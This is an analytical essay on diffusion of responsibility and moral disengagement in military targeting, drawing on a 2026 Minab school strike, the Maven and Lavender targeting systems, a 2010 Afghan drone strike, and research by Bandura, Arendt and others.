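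Sources give different death tolls. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 dead. Iranian state media settled on 168, which the Associated Press treats as the total. The count of 168 children and 14 adults that CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) attributes to state media probably mistakes the total for the number of children.

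*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its Minab investigation on 26 November 2026. The findings had reached Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, in April. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers held back a nearly finished document until after the November elections. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Because the Minab findings were not released, most of what is public about the American review chain there comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be defending their own role in it.

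A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and that two munitions hit it a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). If so, the weapons went where the review chain had sent them. The mission also found that US forces had acted recklessly, as Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports.

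### How the school stayed on the list

American intelligence had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official database staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

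A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but the people who developed targets did not know. The analyst had found the error and written it down. Perhaps the analyst assumed that somebody else would correct the listing, as our warehouse analyst does when she leaves her doubts to the estimator. But the analyst could also have felt fully responsible, used the tool the job provided, and reasonably believed that doing so would correct the listing. Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. The answer matters because the evidence of diffusion would be much stronger if the analyst had a clear way to change the listing and didn't use it.

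Kaine (2026) also writes that the analyst's concerns went unheeded while the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. The repeated approvals alone are weak evidence that each reviewer relied on the previous approval, because independent reviews could also have missed the error. Suppose there were four reviews after 2019, each with an even chance of catching it. If they were independent, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. But the target list contained thousands of entries. If a hundred of them were wrong, about six would survive four such independent reviews, and the public would hear only about those that led to deaths.

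According to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school had been separate from the base for years by then, and the analyst noticed the change in 2019. If these dates are right, even the outdated images probably showed signs of a school. Newer images would have helped, but someone also had to check the listing's description against the images.

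The shortage of staff for such work was long-standing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for it. More recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created in 2022 on Congress's instructions. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

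A former Pentagon official went beyond the available evidence in calling the bombing a natural result of these changes. The wrong listing was years older than the cuts, and the office had existed for more than two years without the error coming to light. The cuts removed people who might have caught it and who would have had information from outside the target folder. It is unknown how likely they were to reach this school before the war.

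### The last checks before the strike

The compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance and subject to review by military lawyers. Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

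Commanders could also have requested vetting of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but whether it took place is not publicly known. If commanders skipped it, they gave up a check that might have saved the school. If the intelligence agencies did vet the building, they presumably relied on the same database or images, so the extra check would have made little difference.

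CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed notices in critical databases warning that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated.

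The table shows the chain as these accounts describe it. The assumptions are inferred from what people did, since nobody has published their testimony.

| Layer | What people knew | What they probably assumed | What could have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Recording the change was enough | Getting the official listing corrected |
| Database staff | The building's old military listing | Nothing had changed since the last review | Comparing the listing with images or public maps |
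| Target developers and lawyers | The listing and the target folder | The intelligence was sound | Asking how old it was |
| Final reviewers | The target and its description | Earlier reviewers had established what it was | Flagging it for image comparison |
| Senior commanders | Much of the intelligence was old | The risk was acceptable | Requesting vetting or postponing the strike |
| Missile crew | Probably coordinates and a launch time | Everyone above had done their job | Very little |

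Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, everyone in the table who could have blocked the target would be responsible. But the commanders had a reason for doubt and the authority to wait, while the crew probably had neither.

### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System, made by the technology company Palantir, is the US military's main software for planning strikes. It combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose munitions. Albergotti describes planners clicking and dragging through work that once took hours or days. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, was built into the system to scan and summarise documents. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. Maven supported nearly all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI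 War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

"Supported" could mean that Maven picked a target, or only that planners opened the target's file in Maven, so it is hard to know whether the school was a machine-recommended target. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources, however, say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound probably came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if the system drew its suggestions from that list. Maven would then have repeated an old human judgement, though someone at a screen might have taken it for a new finding.

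Albergotti's article, published 18 days after the strike, concludes that humans, not AI, were to blame. Analysts had missed changes in the images and publicly available information about the school, which Reuters found even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's further claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is speculation, since a program searching the official database would have found the same naval facility. The article's sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who could explain how such a target normally gets onto the list but not necessarily how this one did.

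In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. It listed four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond this, because AI was only one of the four factors and the Pentagon itself had published nothing. Bloomberg also reported that some command staff had expected Maven to flag bad intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

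Albergotti and Bloomberg contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because a person can make an error that a machine then makes others less likely to catch. People gave the building its military label long before Maven existed, which supports Albergotti. Bloomberg's account mostly concerns why nobody removed the label in time.

Palantir's reply doesn't settle the second matter either, because a company that isn't responsible for a database can still sell software that leads users to think somebody has checked the data. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. If that was true of Maven, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had ordered or built.

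### How far diffusion explains the strike

The expectation that Maven would flag bad intelligence is the best evidence of diffusion in the case. It resembles the attitude associated with more errors in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. But it could also be an honest mistake about what the software did. Someone who believes that a program checks the age of every source may feel entirely responsible for the strike and still see no need to check the dates. Bloomberg's sources described what staff expected of the software, but not whose decision staff thought the strike was.

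This expectation is also in some tension with CNN's account. If databases carried warnings that the intelligence was out of date, senior commanders had those warnings and went ahead, so a missing flag was not the problem at their level. The warnings may never have reached the staff who were relying on Maven. Or staff may have seen them and assumed that the commanders had weighed the risk, in which case they displaced responsibility onto a human authority and the software played little part.

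The commanders' decision looks even less like diffusion of responsibility. According to CNN, they knew about a problem, had the authority to deal with it, and chose speed. They may have felt fully responsible for that choice. In their defence, the warning covered much of the target list rather than any one building, and they could have thought that most of the old entries were still correct. They would probably have been right, but they couldn't tell from the warning which entries those were.

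American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had selected and reviewed the fixed targets beforehand, so the review was less hurried than that rate suggests. The time available for the final recheck is more relevant. If 40 people spent two twelve-hour days rechecking 1,000 targets, with one person per target, each would have about 58 minutes for each target. If every target needed two independent reviewers, each reviewer would have 29 minutes. Requiring an extra signature therefore leaves reviewers less time to examine each target, unless there are more staff or fewer targets.

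Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, because even 29 minutes would be enough to search for a school on a public map. A reviewer also needs a reason to spend those minutes on one building rather than the next, and a listing that several people had already validated gave them none. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence. An error in a shared database can spread in the same way, and faster planning lets it affect more strikes before anyone has time to correct it.

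Bad data therefore explains most of what happened in Minab. If the 2019 correction had reached the official database, the school would very probably have come off the list, even if nobody felt responsible for it. Staffing and speed explain much of why the correction didn't arrive by another route. Diffusion of responsibility may have added to the failure when the analyst's note went no further and when staff relied on Maven, but an ordinary explanation fits each about equally well. Human Rights Watch argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, an argument that doesn't depend on whether anyone felt responsible.

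The organisations' actions afterwards are easier to see, but they are evidence about blame rather than about whether people felt responsible. Palantir pointed to the data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, pointed to its analysts' thorough work. People in both organisations could have felt deeply responsible in private while their spokespeople protected the organisations' reputations.

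Military investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). They could ask each person who they thought was checking what the building was. The case for diffusion would become much stronger if most named somebody else, who in turn named another person, and would nearly disappear if most said they had checked it themselves using the database.

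## Moral disengagement in bureaucratic and automated killing

A reviewer can approve a strike with an easy conscience by assuming that somebody else is checking it. She may also tell herself that the cause is just, that the expected deaths are below the permitted number, or that the people near the target chose to be there. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement covers these excuses. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argues that people mostly refrain from harm because they would condemn themselves for it, but that this self-censure works only when something activates it. People can keep their moral standards and still act cruelly if they come to see the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims in a way that leaves them nothing to condemn.

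### Eight ways to switch off self-censure

Bandura lists eight mechanisms. Each has a plausible counterpart in targeting, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Possible form in targeting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy cause | The folder explains how the strike will help win the war | Surveys about support for war, not about strikes |
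| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a mild or technical name | "Servicing the target" | A laboratory experiment on aggression |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the harm with something worse | "A ground assault would kill more people" | Only plausible |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to an authority | "The system gave it 91 per cent" | Experiments with orders and with recommendations |
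| Diffusion of responsibility | Points to others who share the task | The analyst, estimator and lawyer each do a part | Experiments on shared decisions and shared checking |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | Nobody finds out who was in the building | Experiments with visible and hidden victims |
| Dehumanisation | Regards the victims as less than human | A score or phone number replaces a name | An experiment with degrading descriptions, not scores |
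| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "They should have left the area" | Only plausible |

The evidence is most direct for displacement, since Salatino's cadets felt less responsible when software recommended an action. Bandura writes that people will do what they normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects, as Milgram's experimenter did. But a program can't accept responsibility, so its recommendation may relieve an analyst less than an order would, unless she thinks of the recommendation as coming from the commander who told her to use the program.

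Bandura draws on a 1975 experiment he published with Underwood and Fromson for his account of diffusion of responsibility and dehumanisation. Participants supervised people who were solving problems, and punished poor work with what they believed were electric shocks. Those who set the punishment as a group were harsher than those who set it individually. Participants were also harsher when the researchers had described the problem solvers as like animals rather than in humane terms, and punishment was much harsher still when group responsibility was combined with the animal description.

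The researchers also used a neutral description. A phone number or a score isn't an insult, so it seems closer to that than to the degrading description. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the common claim that reducing people to data dehumanises them.

Bandura's evidence on euphemism comes from another 1975 experiment, in which Diener and colleagues found that people behaved more cruelly when the researchers gave assaults a sanitised name than when they called them aggression. The effect on people who use such words professionally is less clear, because an estimator who writes "collateral damage" all day is also one of the few people in the review chain whose job is to think about civilians.

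Permitted casualty numbers could contribute to moral disengagement through several of the mechanisms. Suppose headquarters lets a strike cell approve any strike with up to five expected civilian deaths, and the estimate for one building is four. Even if the limit exists only to send harder cases to a higher office, the staff could treat the four deaths as already approved by whoever set the limit, which would be displacement of responsibility. They could also stop thinking about the four people once they had compared the two numbers. Both responses are plausible, but a limit does not necessarily produce either, and it might equally make staff look harder for civilians.

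Moral disengagement also requires self-censure that a person can switch off. In the warehouse case, most people in the chain don't know about the patients, so they feel no self-censure about killing them. The theory fits the analyst who saw the queue much better. It might also explain why other people didn't look, because Bandura describes officials who avoid asking obvious questions so they don't learn what they don't want to know. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike could have been doing this, or they could have understood the risk and accepted it.

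Bandura distinguishes a sense of duty to superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's work. He thinks the best functionaries feel a strong duty but no accountability, since somebody who disowned all responsibility would work only when told to. A single rating of responsibility can easily mix up the two. An analyst who rates hers at 6 out of 7 might mean that she would be ashamed to submit a sloppy folder, or to have killed a patient. Only shame about the patient gives her a reason to keep asking questions once the folder is complete.

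### Eight mechanisms or one attitude

Researchers usually measure moral disengagement with questionnaires. In 1996 Bandura and three colleagues gave Italian children 32 statements, four for each mechanism of disengagement. One statement about diffusion of responsibility was that it is unfair to blame any one child in a group for something harmful the group decided to do. The lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* explain that a single factor could account for the answers to all 32. Children who accepted one kind of excuse tended to accept the others, and those with high scores behaved more antisocially.

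This makes the total score useful for predicting behaviour, but it gives little reason to think the eight mechanisms operate separately. A high total also doesn't show whether someone relied on diffusion of responsibility or on another mechanism.

### Prison execution teams

American prisons offer a rare chance to study people who kill as part of an organised procedure. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern states. Execution teams carried out the death penalty, support teams comforted the families of the victim and the prisoner, and the third group were guards who had no part in executions. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, Michael Osofsky completed 246 interviews, and the questionnaire had 19 statements, including one that murderers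 have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes.

The execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, disavowing personal responsibility and dehumanising prisoners. The support teams rejected these views even more firmly than the uninvolved guards did. Staff members' roles therefore seem to have mattered more than their proximity to the execution. Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* summarises the study as finding that disengagement increased with proximity, but that can't be quite right, because the support teams were closer to the execution than the uninvolved guards were.

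Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how prisons divided executions into small tasks. Five people strapped the prisoner down, one each for the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, and the head. A San Quentin guard who had strapped down legs in 126 executions said, "I never pulled the trigger."

The theory holds that disengagement allows people to kill, but people could also kill first and find reasons afterwards. Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, so their involvement seems to have come first. He attributes the change to hearing relatives describe the murders. One member of an execution team was upset by his first execution but unmoved by the next few, and remarked, "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

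Staff may also have chosen the work because they already approved of it. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, which covers 50 of Osofsky's earlier interviews, reports that most of them worked on death row by choice. Staff who kept feeling uneasy may have left, so that the most experienced were those whom executions had never troubled much. Interviewing the same people before their first execution and again after several would help separate these explanations.

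The questionnaire also depends on people having a standard to disengage from. It counts agreement with "an eye for an eye" as disengagement, but someone who sincerely believes in it violates no personal standard by executing a murderer. One executioner said he would stop if he felt the work was against his morals and the Bible. He may have been rationalising, but his questionnaire answers can't establish that.

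The strap-down team is a poor model for most of a review chain, because a guard who fastens the left leg can't discover that the prisoner is innocent. He is largely correct that other people decided. An analyst is more like a juror, because her job is to find out whether the target has been listed correctly. Bandura reports that jurors in capital cases regard the sentence as compelled by their instructions and say that appeal judges will make the final decision. The jurors and the judges could each spare the prisoner, but the jurors rely on the judges to do it. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), when it overturned a death sentence because the prosecutor had told jurors that their decision was not final.

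### Public support for military force

McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) were interviewing a random national sample of Americans by telephone when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. People interviewed after the attacks scored higher on an 11-item scale of moral disengagement than people interviewed before. Respondents with higher scores more strongly supported immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries and bombing Iraq.

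The researchers concluded that disengagement completely mediated the effect of the attacks on support for force. Once they accounted for disengagement scores, being interviewed before or after 11 September made no further difference to a person's support.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that disengagement leads to support for war, because the scale overlaps with the attitude it is meant to explain. Its items included approval of lethal means as well as playing down civilian casualties. The attacks could have convinced people that war was justified, which would have raised both their scores and their support. The Peace Test, a scale common in this research, has the same problem. It asks people how far they agree with using force under 15 conditions (Reichert, *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*).

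Reichert also criticises the field for relying on surveys that don't control for other influences. One exception is an experiment in which contrasting messages about military action briefly changed 73 American students' attitudes to force. This is better evidence than the surveys that arguments can change attitudes, but accepting an argument for war is not the same as moral disengagement, and none of the participants had to approve a strike.

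### Thoughtless officials and committed killers

Writers on the Holocaust had asked much earlier how officials could organise mass murder. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She saw a careerist who talked in clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view, and she coined the phrase "the banality of evil". She described Nazi "language rules", under which officials wrote "resettlement" for deportation and "special treatment" for killing. Arendt thought these terms stopped officials from connecting their work with their ordinary idea of murder, even though they knew what the terms meant. She still held Eichmann guilty and supported his execution.

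In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that a bureaucracy divides a task until each share looks harmless, and keeps most of its staff far from the result. Staff then judge themselves by how well they do their own part, so technical responsibility takes the place of moral responsibility. If Bauman is right, conscientious staff are not much of a safeguard. For example, before a strike that kills patients in a hospital, an estimator may carefully and correctly work out that the houses across the road are out of range.

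Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton began *Crimes of Obedience* (1989) with the massacre at My Lai in 1968, when American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. They explained it with three processes from an article that Kelman had published in 1973:

- **Authorisation:** an authority orders, encourages or tacitly approves violence, so people stop applying their own moral judgement to it.
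- **Routinisation:** the violence becomes a job with steps, which reduces the occasions for moral questions and keeps attention on details.
- **Dehumanisation:** people place the victims outside the group that moral rules protect. Kelman thought that perpetrators also lose part of their own humanity, because they stop acting on their own values.

Routinisation differs from most of Bandura's mechanisms because it doesn't require an excuse. An analyst working through her twenty-first nomination of the morning may never feel she needs one. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's terms to explain the risk of "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements.

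Historians have objected that many perpetrators were not thoughtless. Arendt relied heavily on what Eichmann said in custody and at his trial, where he defended himself by claiming to be a small cog. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth examined conversations he had with Nazi sympathisers in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he expressed pride in his work and regret that the Nazis had not killed more Jews.

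The killers in the mass shootings in eastern Europe stood close to their victims, so distance can't explain what they did. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German police battalion of nearly 500 men whose commander offered to excuse some of them before their first massacre. Only about a dozen accepted at once, and Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those called on to shoot kept doing so. He emphasises conformity as the explanation, while Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) uses much of the same evidence to argue that the men hated Jews and thought the killing was right.

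Bandura cites Goldhagen and answers that cultural hatred makes it easier to disengage moral self-censure. That may be true of people with mixed feelings about the killing, but someone who thinks it is right, like an executioner who believes in an eye for an eye, has no self-censure to disengage.

Bandura also describes Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who put his aircraft between the soldiers and the surviving villagers at My Lai. Thompson told his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and helped fly about a dozen people to safety. He explained that the villagers had been looking at him for help. Bandura takes this as evidence of the power of seeing victims as human, although the soldiers who were shooting villagers could see their faces too.

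The disagreement affects which remedies might work in a strike cell. Plainer language and more time could help a decent official who has stopped thinking about the victims, but they would do little about a commander who wants the strikes and finds a long target list convenient.

### From bureaucracy to software

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of bureaucratised killing to drone crews in *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013). He treats their work as labour that managers and engineers analyse and try to make more efficient. He rejects the popular image of crews as detached video-game players. An organisation can therefore make killing routine while the people who do it still find it distressing, which Bauman's emphasis on distance makes easy to miss.

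Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that autonomous weapons continue a history of systematic killing that includes colonial wars and the Holocaust, though they stress that the cases are not morally equivalent. In each case, somebody sorted people into a category and an organisation used violence against everyone in it, often without passion and with responsibility spread among many people.

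They find all three of Kelman's processes in autonomous weapons. The machine has authority because people of any rank hesitate to challenge something that seems cleverer than they are. Dividing the work among designers, programmers and operators makes the killing routine. The software dehumanises its targets by turning them into patterns of data with probabilities attached, and leaves its users little room for judgement.

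Renic and Schwarz stretch Kelman's idea of authority. He meant an authority that makes violence seem permitted, but they mostly describe automation bias, which can leave people convinced that the decision was their own.

Tank's *Elke Schwarz* extends the concern about autonomous weapons to decision-support systems such as Lavender, arguing that they embed people in a faster chain of action and erode moral restraint. This is harder to argue for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because a person must still approve each target.

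Much of the best evidence in *Crimes of Dispassion* involves no autonomous software. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and troops regarded anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. An army medic recalled that the count created an incentive to kill. An intelligence source said that in the later drone programme a person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier for tracking. These cases support the claim that quotas and crude categories weaken restraint, and they suggest that policy can have this effect without autonomous software.

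The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out targeting rules people have programmed. The ethicist Deane Baker likewise holds that people always make the decision to kill. Renic and Schwarz call these observations true but incomplete, because developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out every rule.

Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 100 of whom belong to a militia. Officers decide that only members are targets and train a system on the phone records of known members. It flags 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else, or 90 members and 99 other people. A taxi driver might be on the list because many of his passengers are in the militia. No officer decided that taxi drivers were targets, so Heller's description leaves out the software's effect on who is treated as a member. But officers did choose the category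 and the threshold for flagging people, and they chose to use the list either knowing its error rate or without measuring it.

Other defenders of autonomous weapons point out that people often kill out of passion. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), which argues against this defence, quotes a summary of the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that machines would not seek revenge or become angry or scared. Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes atrocities, but reply that some of the worst have been cold and organised. They also cite Larry Lewis's finding that people misidentifying targets caused nearly half the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. Software that identified targets more accurately would have saved some of those civilians even if its users felt no responsibility.

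In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether moral objections to autonomous weapons also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. They object to autonomous weapons because, they argue, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. This objection does not clearly apply when a person approves the strike, unless the approval has become a formality.

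The analyst, the estimator and the lawyer in a review chain would work calmly at their desks with or without a recommendation from software, so the contrast between angry soldiers and cold machines is mostly irrelevant to them. Arkin's argument therefore gives little reason to expect improvement here, and software can't have introduced the coldness that worries Renic and Schwarz. Software is more likely to make the work routine by increasing the number of targets that staff get through in a day.

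## What drone crews and strike-cell staff have said

A few people whose job was to approve targets have described the work. The most detailed accounts of working with targeting software come from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. They mostly described Lavender, a system that marked people rather than buildings.

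### How the officers used Lavender

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members and looked for other people who shared them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, usually for a strike at home at night.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate could also have been higher. A senior officer, B., said the army lowered the score threshold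 on days when it ran short of targets, and people with lower scores are less likely to be members.

B. also said he spent about 20 seconds on the remaining check of each target, mainly to make sure that the person was male, which he could tell from a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the error he called common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

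B. did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty would take only 20 minutes, so a lack of time can't explain why they were so brief unless other work filled his day. Instructions from superiors explain it better. The officers said the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, and B. recalled superiors shouting at them to bring more targets. Officers therefore seem to have deferred to Lavender largely because commanders told them to accept its results.

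B. gave another reason for relying on the machine. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

This is the closest any of the officers came to describing a moral buffer. B. may have felt relieved that the decision wasn't his, which is what Cummings feared. But he may instead have felt relieved that targets weren't being chosen out of grief and anger, in which case he could still have felt fully responsible for using a method he thought was fairer. He also said "we took out thousands of people", which doesn't sound as if he thought the machine did it. His remark about being a stamp describes how little he contributed. He would score close to 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, but that score doesn't measure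 how responsible he felt.

One of the other officers said that they treated mistakes statistically, so they could approve a name without being sure about that person. Cummings feared that doctors using the hospital scoring tool would do the same. Another officer called the junior militants "garbage targets", yet thought bombing them more ethical than flattening high-rises for deterrence. Bandura calls this kind of excuse advantageous comparison. A third officer was bothered that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data.

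In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview, Abraham says that when he has only testimony for a claim, he wants at least three sources and often gets four or five. The support for the Lavender claims varies. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000. Two said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed an allowance of up to 20. The 20-second figure, probably the most repeated detail in the debate, seems to come from B. alone.

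### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects these claims. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF says its rules forbid analysts to identify a target from the database alone. It says an analyst must assess the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

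Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software analyses the data first, and the dispute is about how much people do afterwards. The military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army can have a rule requiring independent examination and analysts who spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts conflict over permission, because the officers say the army approved the shortcut and the military says its regulations don't allow one. Logs of which files the analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of this, but the military's statement includes none.

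If both accounts are partly true, responsibility could easily have become diffused. The intelligence officer and the commander would have received a name that a trained analyst seemed to have examined, though the analyst had only listened for a man's voice.

### How a doubt weakened on its way to the commander

People can revise their story by the time they are interviewed, but a recorder captured what the crew of an American Predator drone said on 21 February 2010 as they followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The crew worked from a base near Las Vegas. Video analysts known as screeners watched the same pictures in Florida and sent their observations by text chat. An air controller on the ground passed the crew's reports to the commander of a nearby special forces team.

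The commander approved a helicopter attack on the vehicles, which were carrying about 30 civilians. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reports at least 15 deaths, while *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) reports up to 23. No software had recommended the target, but the case shows what can happen to a doubt in a review chain.

| Who | How they described the children |
|---|---|
| Screeners in Florida | At least one child near a vehicle, later two possible children |
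| Drone crew, among themselves | Unlikely; the screeners were too quick to report children and too slow to report rifles |
| Drone crew, to the air controller | Two possible children, then adolescents or early teens when he asked about their age |
| Air controller | A boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon is just as dangerous |
| Ground commander | Believed that the vehicles held only armed insurgents |

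The last row comes from the military's investigation, as reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Most of the changes were small. "Possible children" is a fair way to pass on an uncertain sighting, and "adolescents" may have been an honest guess from a blurry picture. But the commander, who had to decide, heard less of the original doubt than anyone else. The screeners had done what their job required, as had the analyst who noticed the school in Minab and recorded the change.

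The Predator crew expected insurgents and interpreted what they saw accordingly, so diffusion of responsibility probably isn't the main explanation. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* reports that Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The crew also weren't passive. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that when a gunship watching the same convoy had to leave, its commander knew the troops on the ground would be in greater danger, and the Predator pilot told his crew, "All right, so it's us."

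That remark is the opposite of what a bystander thinks. With one fewer aircraft overhead, the pilot seems to have felt more responsible for the American and Afghan troops, but not for the people in the vehicles. A rating of how responsible the pilot felt would have been high and would not have revealed the danger to the children. Anyone who wants reviewers to feel more responsible therefore has to specify whom they should feel responsible for.

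Diffusion of responsibility is more likely to have affected the screeners. Their mission commander had started adding staff, so more people were watching, but their observations still reached the ground through the same crew. The recording can't show whether they thought reporting a child was enough or assumed someone else would then hold fire. The U.S. Air Force (2010) mentioned failings in communication and decision-making among both ground and air units, which could describe nearly everyone involved.

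### A strike cell with a short chain

In December 2021 The New York Times published accounts from people who had worked with Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed attacks on Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. Its staff worked three shifts in plain offices in Iraq and Syria, sorting through drone footage and reports from local allies. According to The Week's summary of the Times report, the most senior enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, could order a strike.

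Former staff said the cell often got around the rules for protecting civilians. They also said it turned drone cameras away just before impact, as The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq* (2021) reports. Current and former officials defended the unit and called the civilian deaths collateral damage, according to The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians*.

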